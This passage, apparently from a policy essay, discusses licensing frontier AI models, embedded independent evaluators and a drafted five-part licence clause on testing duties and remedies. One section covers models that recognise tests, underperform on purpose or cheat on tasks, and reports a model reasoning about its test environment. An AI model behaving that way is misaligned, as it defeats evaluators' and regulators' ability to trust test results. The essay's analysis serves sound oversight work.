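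Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and bringing the evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly. Anthropic generally withholds the model's architecture because the evaluators may also work for its rivals.

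That is a clear improvement on METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, describes sending six people for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits they worked under (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards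 for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

The independence of evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic will directly pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such ties. A licence should exclude any evaluator that does other significant business with the developer, even if that leaves fewer evaluators to choose from.

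### When a model recognises the test

A well-run evaluation can show that a model is able to do something, but it is harder to show that the model is unable to do it or never will. If a model takes over a defended network, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have underperformed on purpose. Fine-tuning and white-box methods make deliberate underperformance less likely but do not rule it out.

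Behavioural tests are harder still. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppose also that such a model passes 90 per cent of the time, because it nearly always detects the test, and that a harmless model passes 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the 10 per cent chance to only about 9.5 per cent. If the test-detecting model passed half the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 5.5 per cent. Repeating the test helps little when the model recognises it every time.

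METR saw signs of this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

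Even an AAL-4 audit would not fully solve this, because it is mainly meant to catch a company that deceives its auditors. A licence can at least limit what the developer claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for a leading AI research conference. Researchers who could not share their evidence even in confidence could still describe it, but not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold. A certificate under a licence could likewise state what testers found under named conditions, without calling the model safe.

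### An illustrative clause

The five-part clause below is the author's illustration and does not come from any existing licence. It suits a private licence, but a regulator could attach nearly the same words to a government permission. The developer, the licensee and an independent Reviewer all sign the licence, so the first two cannot amend the clause without the Reviewer's agreement. They could still end the licence and sign another, which is one reason a government permission is safer.

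Suppose a developer tests a new model for three business days and wants to release it on the fourth. The licence names five other developers as comparators, and the most thorough of them spent 15 business days testing its latest model.

> 1. Before releasing a model that solves at least half of the screening tasks, the Developer shall test it for at least ten business days, with and without its safeguards, and give the Reviewer full access throughout. The Developer shall make at least ten attempts at each task in Schedule A, with at least 100 million tokens per attempt. The Reviewer shall check the scoring against the full records. "Release" includes a limited trial with outside users. Nothing in parts 2 to 5 reduces this minimum.

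The developer is seven days short, and the Reviewer can establish this from a calendar without deciding what a reasonable developer would do.

Smaller developers have the best reason to object. An outside assessment at the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for AAL-1 would cost $600,000, which is 0.12 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million but 12 per cent for one earning $5 million. If Schedule A contained 20 tasks, computing for the runs with and without safeguards would add $200,000 at $5 per million tokens. The screening tasks spare small companies with weak models most of this expense. A small company with a dangerous model would still have to pay, as a small nuclear operator would, though a public fund could help it.

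The minimum would also be excessive for a trivial update, so a drafter could exempt an update that the Reviewer has compared with the last fully tested version. Comparing it only with the previous release would let small increases add up, as they may under the European code.

### The comparators

> 2. Beyond the minimum, the Developer shall test at least as thoroughly as the most thorough Comparator in Schedule B tested its latest released model. The Reviewer shall choose that Comparator by considering time, attempts, elicitation and outside access together. The Developer may use another method if the Reviewer finds it equally likely to reveal the danger. The Developer's launch date, costs and other commercial interests are irrelevant.

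The developer must now do 15 days of testing but has done only three. It might reply that it used five times as many staff and did 15 days' work in that time. The Reviewer could accept this for repeated runs, which computers can do in parallel. It should be more sceptical if the work involved designing a new test, finding its faults and trying again, because each step depends on the one before.

The clause uses the most thorough comparator because a duty tied to the median can fall when the middle companies cut their testing. Under this clause, the duty holds steady as long as one company keeps its standards up. The clause also takes one company's testing as a whole, so the developer cannot object that no company does everything required. But if all the comparators test too briefly, part 2 does not correct the problem. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually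 cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests. A drafter who agrees should raise the minimum.

Comparators may refuse to reveal how they test, and the licence does not oblige them to help. The Reviewer can partly avoid this problem by asking only how much testing they did. A company can disclose that it spent 15 days and made ten attempts per task without revealing its elicitation techniques. If a comparator discloses nothing, the Reviewer has to use its published reports or leave it out of the comparison. An evaluator that has worked inside a comparator may know the answer but be unable to use it. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the embedded METR team cannot share its work even with other METR researchers.

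Competition law also limits what rival developers can tell each other. A company that shares its testing schedule may reveal when it plans to launch, and rivals that agree on how long to test may in effect agree to delay their products. A safety motive does not automatically excuse such conduct. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding among themselves because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

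The Reviewer should therefore collect figures from each comparator separately, and only for models already on sale. Companies planning a merger similarly let a "clean team" see confidential data but keep that team out of decisions where the data could create a conflict. Until 2023 the US antitrust agencies had a safe harbour for surveys of health-care providers, and companies in other industries followed it too. An outsider had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure.

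Part 2 cannot fully meet those old conditions even with five comparators, because the highest figure always belongs to one company, whereas a median can hide individual answers. When the Reviewer tells the developer to test for 12 more days, the developer learns that another company took 15 days. The harm to competition is probably small, since the figure describes a finished test. Government permission would reduce the legal risk further, because developers would be obeying the state rather than agreeing among themselves.

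### Adjusting for technical risk

> 3. Greater potential harm, or greater doubt about the model's abilities, requires more testing. Technical difficulty reduces the duty in part 2 only if the Reviewer agrees in writing before the Developer omits the work. The Developer shall supply its reasons and evidence. The Reviewer shall decide within five business days and publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details.

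The developer asks for two reductions in the duty. It first argues that a full cyber evaluation is unnecessary because the model refused every request to attack a network. The Reviewer rejects this because someone might get round the refusals. The developer then notes that two days of the comparator's testing covered attacks hidden in images, while its own model accepts only text. The Reviewer agrees to omit that work, which reduces the duty to 13 days.

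A developer might fear that the Reviewer will never agree to anything, since the Reviewer is blamed if a model causes harm but loses nothing from a delay. British nuclear regulation shows that this fear is realistic. A Reviewer that depends on the developer's fees may instead agree too easily. Requiring the Reviewer to publish its reasons helps with both problems, and a developer that thinks a refusal is unreasonable should be able to appeal to an independent expert. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests paying the Reviewer from a central fund and letting someone other than the developer choose it.

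### Replacing an obsolete test

> 4. Schedule A shall state the question that each test is used to answer and list a substitute for that test. The Reviewer shall review the schedule every 1 January and 1 July. The substitute applies to all testing that starts after (a) the test's operator withdraws the test, (b) two released models complete 90 per cent of its tasks, or (c) the Reviewer finds that the test cannot be scored reliably. The Reviewer shall then name a new substitute within 30 days. The Developer shall not release a model until the test or its substitute has given a usable result.

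Suppose the developer spent its three days on a public benchmark that two rival models had nearly completed the month before. The developer's score on that benchmark no longer counts, and it must use the substitute, a network with active defenders. If the licence had named only the old benchmark, a court that followed the Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning on the closed FDA route would be unlikely to add a replacement. The scoring rule covers results like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, where cheating left several long tasks uninformative.

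Few companies would willingly sign a contract if someone else could later raise its cost. The licence could therefore require the developer's consent, or an independent expert's decision, for any replacement test that costs more than twice as much as the test it replaces. This limit might sometimes exclude the best test, but many developers would probably refuse the whole clause without it.

Six months between reviews may still be too long for cyber tests, so the substitute takes effect as soon as a test becomes obsolete.

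### Remedies up to a halt

> 5. (a) If the Developer's records are late or incomplete, it shall correct them within five business days, or the Reviewer shall publish the failure. (b) If the Developer has not completed a required test, it shall do so, and the Licensee's fees for the model shall not fall due until the test is complete. (c) The Developer shall not release the model to anyone until the Reviewer certifies that testing is complete. If a test shows that the model can cause a harm named in Schedule A, the safeguards must first pass a repeat test. (d) If the Developer releases the model without a certificate, it shall withdraw the model until the Reviewer issues one, and the Reviewer or the Licensee may ask a court to order the withdrawal.

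The developer has completed three of its 13 days, so it has to wait at least ten more business days, or two weeks. It can end the halt by finishing the work, and nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous. If the model then takes over the defended network, the halt continues until the safeguards pass a repeat test.

A rival could launch during those two weeks, which is a real drawback of binding one company by contract, but the developer can avoid most of the delay by starting its tests earlier. The clause does need an exception for urgent repairs, because otherwise a model with a dangerous flaw would stay on the market while the Reviewer tested the version that fixed it.

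Enforcement in court is less certain. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the expected loss, and the licensee's loss from a skipped test is hard to estimate. Part 5 therefore delays the licensee's fees instead of imposing a large fine. A judge might also hesitate to enforce a private contract by ordering a product off the market. The Reviewer has no commercial stake in the launch and is more likely than the licensee to ask for such an order, but it would need enough money to sue a large company.

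The court also could not undo a release if the developer had published the model's weights, because withdrawing the model would not remove the copies that other people had already downloaded.
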